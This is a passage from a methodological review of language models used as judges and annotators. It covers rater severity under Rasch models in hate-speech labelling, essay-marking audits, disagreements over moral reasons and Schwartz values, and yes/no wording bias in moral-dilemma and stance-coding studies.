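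| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 |

All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, which here means they more readily judged comments to be hateful. The models also differed considerably from one another. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful response were about three times GPT-5.4's.

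Sachdeva and Boudol then estimated severity for 33 models and compared it with a general capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis. More capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52, so capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity. Among the nine models in the table, the more severe ones are also closer to the median person. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment as possible causes, but the correlation is not enough to tell which of these is responsible. The 33 models do not include the leading models of late 2026.

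A scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the language models' ratings alone ordered 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The comments range from supportive to genocidal, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The two scales differed more at the extreme end, where the items on dehumanization, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the language models' scale. The models' response thresholds on these three items were also out of order. Each response should be the most likely one for some range of comments, but some of the middle responses never were. Kennedy and colleagues had found the same problem with human raters on the genocide item and reduced that item to two responses. Krippendorff's alpha among the language models was still 0.758 for violence, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem with the response scale.

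### Severity that varies by item, target and question order

A single severity estimate fully describes a judge only if the judge is equally strict across all items, groups and conditions. Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning when a rater's severity changes with the group or condition, as when an examiner is harsher on one group of students. Researchers can check for such changes by adding a term to the model that lets each judge's severity shift for each item or group, then testing whether the shift differs from zero.

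Sachdeva and Boudol found 30 significant shifts among the 90 combinations of nine models and ten items. Chance alone would produce about nine at the loosest significance level they mark. Every model was more lenient on the overall hate speech question than its general severity predicted, and most were stricter on dehumanization, violence and genocide. A researcher who asked only the overall question would therefore conclude that the models see far more hate than people do, but asking only about genocide might lead to the opposite conclusion.

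The shifts by target were more numerous, with 82 of 126 significant across 14 groups. That analysis used the 5,990 comments, so even small shifts could reach significance. All nine models found hatefulness more readily in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally found it less readily than predicted in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally found it less readily than predicted, and the less capable ones more readily. If a study used one of these models to compare how much hatred different groups face online, these shifts would bias the comparison even after correcting for the model's overall severity.

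The shifts are relative to human scores, but human raters have shifts of their own. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators in the same corpus were more likely to see hateful features in comments aimed at their own racial group. They call this "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because there is no true label to compare the annotators against. The same caution applies to the language models. If the corpus had few Muslim annotators, the human scores for comments about Muslims might be too low, and every model would then seem to flag those comments too readily.

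Most models became stricter when Sachdeva and Boudol reversed most of the questionnaire, so that it began with genocide and moved toward sentiment. Only the four least capable of the nine changed significantly: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For GPT-OSS, the odds of choosing the more hateful response fell by nearly half, a shift of about 0.6 logits, which is more than half the distance between the most and least severe models in the table. The original printed prompt also includes an example of dehumanizing language that the reversed one omits, so order may not explain the whole change. Asking each item in a separate prompt changed most severities by less than 0.2, but it lowered MiniMax's from −0.40 to −1.03.

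### Local thresholds or different meanings

A judge that is strict only on the genocide item may have a higher threshold for that item or may interpret it more narrowly. The added term in the Rasch model cannot distinguish between these causes. It only raises or lowers the judge's severity for the whole item, so either cause would appear as a threshold specific to that item.

Sachdeva and Boudol looked at the individual comments on which people and language models differed most. One comment described violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both the people and the models agreed that it called for violence, but 75% of the people and only one of the nine models (11%) agreed that it called for genocide. Another comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, which 65% of people and 22% of models considered dehumanizing. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models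 read the severe items more literally than people did. On the overall question, however, the models tended to answer yes whenever negative language appeared near the name of a group. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training caused this tendency.

If the models differ from human raters on the genocide item because they apply it literally, the disagreement is substantive, and the item's wording supports the models' ratings. The item covers comments that call for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", which is narrower than violence against members of a group. Many of the human raters may have used it to express how extreme they found the comment. But comments picked for their large disagreements would look striking even if the models only had a higher threshold. A better test would compare how people and models order comments on this item alone. If the models only had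 a higher threshold, they would rank a furious comment about beating people up in the same place as human raters did. If they applied the item literally, they would rank a calm proposal to exterminate a people above the furious comment, even where human raters did the reverse.

The effect of question order looks more like a shift in the labeling threshold. Nearly all the items kept their wording, and a model may rate an insult as milder just after answering a question about mass killing.

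Some rating-scale models drop the assumption that all raters share a scale. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. The number each person labeled racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. Their statistical model estimated how many scales the raters used and assigned each rater to one. It put six raters on one scale and four on another, and the two scales had a correlation of 0.60. Thresholds still varied widely within each group. Raters 1 and 9 shared a scale but had thresholds of 2.03 and −0.09, so they disagreed mostly about how racist a comment had to be to get the label. Raters 7 and 8 disagreed about which comments were more racist, because they used different scales, though their thresholds were both 0.03. The two groups differed most over opinionated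 political comments. The split into exactly two groups is tentative because the study had only ten raters of similar background, but the method would work equally well with ten language models.

Another approach is to fit the Rasch model, subtract what it predicts, and study what remains. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did this for 1,600 news summaries, which eight people and 17 small open-weight models rated on four dimensions. They fitted separate Rasch models to the people and the language models, and measured how far the ratings of each summary departed from the predictions. When they used only the three expert raters and the larger language models, the two panels' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation between their departures was only 0.09. The summaries that people rated inconsistently were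 therefore mostly different from those that the language models rated inconsistently. The departures show where a panel is divided or the Rasch model fits badly, but finding out why requires reading the summaries.

### A pre-registered audit of essay raters

Hate speech is an unusual subject because developers train models to be wary of it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for the same kinds of rater effects in essay marking, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored every essay three times.

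On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher choosing a judge by correlation would have had no warning of the 219-point spread. Trained people differ much less in severity. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the language models' averages spread over 15–33% of it.

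Eleven of the twelve judges gave the Brazilian essays lower marks than people had, whereas the models in the hate speech study chose the higher responses more readily than people. Models are therefore not generally reluctant to use the top of a scale. A particular model's severity isn't stable either. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient judge of the Portuguese essays but only average on the English ones. Replacing the five-part marking scheme with a single overall mark changed judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the judges' order of severity almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (0.56). Updating a model can affect marks as much as switching to a different judge, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

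Sunkavalli also estimated how much of the variation in marks came from differences between judges' averages (16.7%) and how much from disagreements specific to a judge and an essay (14.3%). Subtracting each judge's average severity would therefore remove only about half of the systematic variation between judges. The other half could come partly from some judges using a narrower range of marks, rather than entirely from different ideas of good writing. To check, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human rater's score and compared the judges' marks with the other rater's, so that errors in the grouping could not create a false pattern. In two of the four sets of essays, all eleven judges were harsher on the better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite.

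Calibrating each judge on 100 essays with human marks reduced the typical error on other essays only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of the whole collection, judged by the human marks. Calibration cut that to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed 16%. The human marks came from online correction platforms and also contain errors, which account for some of the remaining disagreement.

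Several of the hypotheses fixed in advance failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change the ranking of judges by agreement with people, but the changes were no larger than chance would produce, though the test could have detected only large ones. Sunkavalli also expected a new version of a judge to differ in severity but not in agreement with people. In four of five comparisons between versions, agreement changed as well.

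Because every judge scored every essay, the judges' average scores put them in the same order of severity as the Rasch model did. The model is more useful when judges see different texts, as human raters usually do.

### Correcting human labels for severity

Human reference labels may depend on who rated which text. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzes ratings that OpenAI published with a 2020 study of summarization. Fifteen people rated news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. The paper's Rasch model gives each rater separate response thresholds, so it can distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids both ends of the scale.

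T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction for rater strictness, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Harsh raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale, had scored one of these two models. If the correction is right, the raw ratings obscured the success of the training method that the original study was designed to test.

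But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries, because a joint version could not be estimated, and they call the work a proof of concept. A model fitted to one source cannot separate low quality from harshness shared by all of that source's raters, so the results give stronger reason to doubt the old ranking than to trust the new one. They still matter for studies of language models as judges, since a language model that seems lenient compared with a few harsh annotators may seem ordinary compared with a larger group.

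### The assumption of a single scale

Sachdeva and Boudol's findings concern one construct, hate speech, in a mostly English corpus. They took one answer per comment from each model, although most models answer somewhat differently when run again. They argue that the large number of comments makes up for this, but the severities and the item shifts are based on only 70 comments.

The Rasch model also makes assumptions that language models may not meet. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, the standard version assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is constant across everything it rates. A judge that is poor at separating hateful comments from others (low d′) may therefore get an ordinary severity estimate, and only a check of how well its ratings fit the Rasch model would reveal the problem. More flexible versions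 let consistency vary but have more parameters to estimate.

The assumption of a single scale is harder to satisfy for values than for hate speech. The ten Schwartz values cannot serve as ten items on one scale, because a text that strongly expresses tradition need not express stimulation at all. Each value would need its own scale with several questions. For security, the questions might be whether the text mentions a danger, whether it gives safety as a reason for acting, and whether it puts safety above other goals. Most judges should answer yes most often to the first question and least often to the last. A judge with the opposite order would be applying a different definition of security, and subtracting its severity would not make its scores comparable with the others'.

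## Studies of the reasons behind the labels

Error rates and severity estimates are only indirect evidence of how a judge interprets a text. Several 2026 studies looked for differences in interpretation more directly, by asking judges for their reasons or making them choose between easily confused values.

### The principles behind moral judgments

Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as labels for their 500 moral cases covering five kinds of moral judgment. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88–89% of labels, and four open models matched it on 79–86%.

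In the cases about everyday morality, coders who judged an action wrong also ticked the principles behind that judgment, from a list of ten that included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues compared two coders' ticks by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both ticked divided by the number at least one ticked. If a person ticks harm and truthfulness and a model ticks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The first two rows of the table give Jaccard overlap, and the other two give the share of pairs that chose the same answer where only one was allowed.

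| Reasons compared | Among people | Among frontier models | Among open models | Between people and models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday morality: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Duties and excuses: what is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice: why an expectation is reasonable or not | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

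Machidon and colleagues conclude that people and models often reach the same judgment on different moral grounds. The evidence from the ticked principles is weaker than it looks. On everyday morality, the overlap between people and models was only 0.07 lower than the overlap among people, which was itself only 0.420. The human–model figure also combines the frontier models with the weaker open ones.

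A looser threshold for ticking could also produce that gap. If a person ticks only harm, and a model ticks harm, respect and justice, the overlap is 0.33 even if both consider harm the main issue. Suppose two people typically share one of the 2.4 principles they tick between them, an overlap of about 0.42. If a model added an average of half a principle the person had not ticked per case, the overlap would fall to about 0.35.

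The published shares of each principle could reflect either a looser threshold or real disagreement. Harm makes up 41.3% of the principles people ticked and 34.7% of those the frontier models ticked, while respect rises from 18.4% to 25.7%. Longer lists would have this effect, because they lower the share of the most common principle. The published figures don't include the number of principles each coder ticked per case. If the models only had a looser threshold, their lists would be longer and would contain nearly everything that people ticked. Asking the models to rank the principles, and keeping only as many as the person had ticked, would then remove most of the gap.

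The single-choice questions are better evidence of a real difference, since nobody could tick more than one answer. When judging excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one case, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The models seem to have judged the theft rather than the excuse. Both labels fit this case, though, so people and models may have understood it the same way and disagreed over which fault matters more.

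Another case looks more like a difference in threshold. A seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All five human annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models require a more formal entitlement before they count someone as deserving something. The annotators all came from a broadly Central European background, so other people might have agreed with the models.

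### Which Schwartz values models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the main value in a text, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten Schwartz values. Two language models had independently assigned each text the same value, which became the reference label. Two people from a group of twelve then labeled each text, and each had to choose one primary value. At least one person agreed with the reference on 95.0% of the texts, but the two people chose the same value on only 62.4%.

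The researchers then had 21 models rank the three best-fitting values for each text, and analyzed the 20 that reliably gave usable answers. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9%, compared with 78.1% for individual human labels. Language models had chosen the reference labels, and the set includes only texts on which those models agreed, so the higher score does not show that Gemma-4-26B identifies values better than people do.

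Requiring a judge to pick one value largely removes the effect of a general threshold. Suppose a judge finds evidence *e<sub>i</sub>* for value *i*, has a threshold *t<sub>i</sub>* for it, and picks the value with the largest *e<sub>i</sub>* − *t<sub>i</sub>*. If the threshold is the same for all ten values, it lowers every score equally and does not change which value is picked. A lenient judge and a strict one therefore give the same answer if they rank the values alike. Thresholds that differ by value, like the item-specific severities in the hate speech ratings, do not cancel out.

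In 50.9% of the errors, the model confused related values that are neighbors on Schwartz's circle. The figure was 24.4% in a baseline that shuffled each model's wrong answers while preserving how often it got each value wrong and how often it wrongly used each label. The reference value was the model's second or third choice in 67.7% of the errors, compared with about 22% under random ranking.

Several confusions ran mostly in one direction:

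| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Chetvergov and colleagues read 62 texts that at least half the models had confused in the same way. Models often interpreted concern for everyone as care for particular people, or following a rule as a way of staying safe. These are substantive misreadings, but a high threshold for universalism could produce much of the first row. The models chose universalism for only 5.8% of texts, although it was the reference for 10%. A model with a high threshold for that label would usually choose the most similar value, benevolence, instead, and would rarely make the reverse mistake. The shuffled baseline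 does not rule this out, because it assigns the displaced texts to other values at random. Adjusting each model's scores until it used every value equally often would show which confusions remain.

Models seem to confuse stimulation and hedonism in both directions, though an individual model may do so mostly in one. SOLAR-10.7B labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. GLM-4.7-Flash labeled 41% of the achievement texts as self-direction. The same confusion could explain why GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed about the story moral on creating something new.

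The models saw only the names of the values, whereas the human annotators had definitions and examples. Definitions might have prevented some of the confusions. The errors also biased the totals. Across all the models, the share of texts assigned to self-direction, stimulation or hedonism was 4.9 percentage points too high.

### How judges weigh what they agree on

Judges can also agree on what a text contains but reach different verdicts because they weight its features differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *JudgeProfile* for judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers and asked 21 models which answer was better overall. In separate prompts, the models also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. An attribute judgment counted only if the model made the same judgment with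 the two answers in reverse order.

Two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgments when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These averages exclude two models that strongly favored answers based on their position; including them lowers the second figure to 83.6%. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about a home workout. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent judgments on insight found the first more insightful.

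To measure the weights, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgments:

probability of choosing answer A ≈ σ(*b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>87</sub>*d*<sub>87</sub>)

Each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Each judge's weights were very similar when estimated from different halves of the data, with reliabilities of at least 0.91, but weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. The correlation was still only 0.58 when the researchers used the same attribute judgments for every judge, so different readings of the attributes do not explain the difference in weights. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

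Differences in how judges weight attributes do not account for all the disagreement. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% of the time on the correctness of the final answer, which are among the attributes that most influence verdicts. Guessing would give about 50%. The overall agreement rate of 85.9% is high partly because it includes easier comparisons and omits those on which a judge wavered. A stricter comparison used only cases where two judges shared at least 20 usable attribute judgments and agreed on all of them. They still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, though they may have differed on attributes the comparison left out.

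Two judges can weigh the same features differently even if neither has misread anything, and changing a judge's general threshold would not remove that difference. This can also happen in value coding when a category has several parts, as security does in Wu and Piper's codebook. Two judges may agree that a story is about family harmony and involves no danger, but disagree about whether harmony alone is enough for the label. Asking about safety and harmony separately would reveal this, and a codebook could then specify how much each part counts.

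None of these studies establishes what caused a label. Machidon and colleagues explicitly treat the models' reasons as statements to compare with people's, not as evidence of how the models reached their answers. In Chetvergov and colleagues' response format, the model wrote its one-line reason after ranking the values, so the reason may not have influenced the ranking. The weights in Cao and colleagues' study come from behavior, but an attribute can predict a verdict without influencing it. For example, a judge that favors answers for their length will appear to value detail, because longer answers tend to be more detailed. People's stated reasons may also differ from what led them to a label, so agreement on reasons does not prove that a person and a model reached a label in the same way.

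### Texts with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements arise because the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) distinguish two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, and vague if it does not specify where to draw the line. Their example of ambiguity is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognize it as a slur from the Second World War. Ambiguity leads to substantive disagreement, while vagueness leads to different thresholds. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that many terms are both. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical or emotional harm, and even when a codebook specifies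 emotional harm, it remains unclear how upset someone must be for the label to apply.

A later paper from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), studies what happens when raters must choose one answer although they find several reasonable, a condition it calls rating indeterminacy. Its alternative to a forced choice is a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

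In an invented case, 20 of 100 people think that only "yes" is reasonable for a text, 40 think that only "no" is, and 40 accept both. If the people who accept both choose "yes" a quarter of the time, the forced-choice result is 30% "yes". A judge with the same response sets in the same proportions would say "yes" in 50% of repeated runs if it chose "yes" three quarters of the time when it accepted both. The judge would look wrong, although it differs from people only in how it chooses when it accepts both answers. But 30% "yes" could also come from 30 people who accept only "yes" and 70 who accept only "no", so forced choices cannot show whether people disagree or are undecided.

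In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation by forced choice could select judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), suggests adding a "maybe" option to yes-or-no tasks for texts where both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per text with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. In value coding, the option would separate texts that a coder considers borderline from those that coders confidently read differently.

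### Sorting texts by human consensus

If some texts have several defensible labels, a judge's overall agreement with people combines clear cases with contested ones. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) grouped texts by high, partial or low human consensus and measured the judges' agreement in each group. The study used human quality ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code, so its results concern software rather than values, but the statistical problem it found applies to any contested text.

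The researchers selected the summaries whose adequacy of content the human raters disagreed about most, which guaranteed low agreement among those same raters. GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform people on these summaries. Its alpha with the median human rating was 0.45 for Java code and 0.41 for Python, while alpha among the human raters was close to zero. When the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the contested summaries, the person's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same comparison.

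Comparing a judge with the median of a panel also gives the judge an advantage, because a median is steadier than one person's rating. On descriptions with little consensus about how well they explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's alpha with the panel's median was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among individual people. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other raters, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Machidon and colleagues' label results have the same mismatch. Their frontier models matched the human majority about as often as individual people agreed with one another (88.1% of labels), but this does not mean the models represent the group as well as a person would.

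Disagreement among people does not explain all the differences between people and models. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of only 0.52–0.68 on the content of summaries that all three people had rated identically. The models may have judged the content differently or used the five-point scale more harshly or generously. A rank correlation would help to distinguish these explanations.

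### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

Researchers who treat disagreement as error assume that each text has one true label. On that view, several coders are useful because their mistakes partly cancel out. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the mistakes into three parts:

error = difficulty of the text + lasting tendency of the coder + momentary noise

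The second part includes a coder's tendency to say yes too readily, and the third includes slips made when tired. In an extended version of the model, the true label can also differ between coders, as it might when people judge whether a joke is hateful. Chew and colleagues found evidence for all these sources of variation in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their framework includes a way to check whether a task fits better with one shared truth or several individual ones.

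*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) takes the opposite view for subjective tasks, arguing that no single correct label exists and that disagreement is part of what researchers are measuring. It recommends a separate estimate for each perspective. A study of humility in social media posts might then report that 12% of posts express humility as one group of readers understands it and 4% as another does, instead of a single figure of 8% that describes neither group.

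Standard validation methods usually favor the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, simulated a larger and a smaller group of people with different views. When the larger group dominated the panel, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, no matter how closely it matched that group's labels. But when human agreement was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed, so the study recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

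Keeping every disagreement would preserve mistakes along with valid readings. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people label the logical links between sentences, attributes some variation to misinterpretation and examines the cues behind individual labels to estimate how much. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) notes that the distribution of labels alone reveals little about why annotators disagree.

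When counting values, it is better to remove slips and differences in threshold but keep stable differences in reading. If coders repeatedly give the same conflicting readings and can point to words that support them, averaging their labels hides a choice about what to count. Replacing the coders with several language models would not resolve that choice, because the models could all agree on one reading of a text that divides human readers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that models' judgments vary less than people's, and the frontier models in Machidon and colleagues' study overlapped far more with one another than people did.

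## Experiments that change the question and measure the shift in labels

Two judges differ in many ways, so comparing their existing labels rarely shows why one returns yes more often. An experiment can keep the judge and the text the same and change only the question. If the labels shift by more than they do when the same question is repeated, the new question caused the shift. If the new question asks for the same thing in other words, the judge's reading of the text should not change, so the shift must come mostly from how it turns that reading into an answer. The effect of question order on the severity of hate-speech judges was one such result. In the most thorough experiments, the models answer moral or practical questions instead of coding values, but a value judge that must return yes or no makes the same kind of choice.

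### Approve and oppose

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Varying how much the models reasoned gave 23 configurations, and the study ran 1.35 million trials in total. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. The basic tool is the flip pair. For example, one prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" of the rule-breaking course, and the other changes a single word to ask "Do you OPPOSE" it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other.

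Let *p<sub>+</sub>* be the share of runs in which the model says yes to "approve", and *p<sub>−</sub>* the share in which it says no to "oppose". Both answers favor breaking the rule. Huang combines them in two ways:

*z* = *p<sub>+</sub>* + *p<sub>−</sub>* − 1

*b* = *p<sub>+</sub>* − *p<sub>−</sub>*

Here *z* estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always keep the rule) to +1 (always break it). This *z* is unrelated to the function z that converts shares into distances on a bell curve. *b* estimates response bias, and is zero if both wordings give the same result, positive if the model favors "yes" and negative if it favors "no".

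Suppose a model says yes to "approve" in 40% of runs and yes to "oppose" in 30%. Then *p<sub>+</sub>* is 0.40 and *p<sub>−</sub>* is 0.70, so *z* = 0.10 and *b* = −0.30. The model leans slightly toward breaking the rule and is clearly biased toward answering "no". Asking only the first question would give 40% support for breaking the rule, while asking only the second would give 70%.

A negative *b* is consistent with a strict threshold, because a model that answers yes only when the reasons are strong will often decline both to approve and to oppose. A neutral model will often do the same, and a model may also be biased toward the word "no". To separate these explanations, Huang varied the order of the two answers in the prompt and, in other prompts, replaced yes and no with arbitrary labels such as A and B.

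### Words, positions and verdicts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91, which means that on average it said no at least 91% of the time to both questions. This figure rests on fewer than half of the planned sets of prompts, because the program could not read all of the model's answers. Huang traced −0.70 of the bias to the words themselves and −0.21 to their position, since the model also favored whichever answer came last. With "no" printed first, the bias would therefore be about −0.49. When letters stood for the answers, the model had no detectable preference for the negative verdict, so it seems to have avoided the word "yes" rather than been cautious about approving. As a yes-or-no judge, such a model could look strict even if it required no more evidence than other judges.

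GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. Its bias on the ordinary flip pair was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so it would have passed a simple flip test. But when Huang used letters to stand for yes and no, and balanced the verbs, letters and printed order, Luna had a pull of +0.42 toward the letter that meant yes, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The pull appeared with all five sets of labels and at all three levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar pull, of about +0.3.

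Huang describes this as a bias that the ordinary test hides. But a general preference for affirming should also make Luna say "yes" to both ordinary questions, unless an aversion to the word happened to cancel it. A follow-up experiment also casts doubt on Huang's explanation. Luna's pull was large when Huang swapped one verb, but it fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question.

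More reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word in place.

All of these biases are largest where a model is undecided. Huang describes the two answers in a flip pair by

*p<sub>±</sub>* = σ((θ ± *m*) ÷ *s*)

where θ is the model's stance as measured by separate numerical ratings, *m* is the strength of the pull, *s* is how gradually the answers change with the stance, and σ converts the result into a probability. With *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) would favor breaking the rule in 62% of runs under one wording and 38% under the other. At θ = 0.5 the figures would be 95% and 88%. The pull is the same in both cases, but its effect shrinks from 24 percentage points to 7. A value judge checked only on clear texts could therefore seem immune to wording and still give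 unstable labels on borderline ones.

The number of trials makes the results look more general than they are. Two of the twenty dilemmas triggered refusals in some models, so the main analysis uses only eighteen. More trials make the averages for those eighteen more precise but show little about how the models would handle other dilemmas.

### Where a stance begins

In another part of the study, the models stated in their own words what they would do. Two judges, one a Claude Opus model and the other a GPT model, then recorded which course each answer chose, or that it made no clear commitment. This is stance coding, and the two judges agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 answers that both scored. The published totals are enough to work out the full breakdown:

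| | GPT judge: commitment | GPT judge: no clear commitment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus judge: commitment | 22,471 | 146 | 22,617 |
| Opus judge: no clear commitment | 13 | 111 | 124 |
| Total | 22,484 | 257 | 22,741 |

The judges never named opposite courses of action, so all 159 disagreements are about whether an answer made a commitment. In 146 of them, the GPT judge was the one that found no commitment.

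A difference in threshold explains this well. Answers range from a firm choice of one course, through hedging, to a firm choice of the other, and a judge has to decide how firm the wording must be to count as choosing either course. A stricter judge puts more answers in the middle category. A judge that misunderstood the two courses would instead sometimes label an answer with the opposite course.

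Matching the judges' rates of "no clear commitment" could remove up to 133 of the 159 disagreements. At least 26 would remain, or about 0.1% of the answers. Random variation could produce that many, since the Opus judge was inconsistent on 0.2% of answers and the GPT judge on 0.7% when each labeled a sample three times. However, 77 of the disagreements came from a single dilemma. The models may have hedged more there, or the judges may have applied different standards for what counted as a choice.

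Huang also labeled 120 difficult answers, most of them near the boundary, without seeing the judges' labels. These labels matched the Opus judge's 88% of the time and the GPT judge's 78%. On 25 answers that came up twice, Huang's two labels matched 88% of the time, so even one person had trouble placing the boundary consistently. In the comparisons with the two judges, Huang and a judge named opposite courses only once.

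The boundary affected few labels here because the prompt required the models to decide, and nearly all of them did. In audits of political stance, where chatbots have more room to hedge, the same difference between judges could change many more labels. The choice of judge would then affect the share of neutral answers or refusals much more than the direction of the committed answers.

Strong models also have trouble separating "neutral" from a stance in ordinary stance coding. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favor" with "against" far less often than Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, but their error counts involving "neutral" were much closer to Jev's. The prompt used "neutral" for texts with no stance, unrelated texts, plain reports and ambiguous texts, so some of these errors may come from this broad definition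 as well as the threshold.

In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three models placed quotations from cognitive science on a seven-band scale of realism. Pairs of models chose the same band 78.4% of the time, and the same or an adjacent band 88.4% of the time. Slightly more than half of the disagreement (11.6 of 21.6 percentage points) therefore involved a gap of more than one band, although the paper concludes that most disagreement is local.

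### Stated base rates and the order of answers

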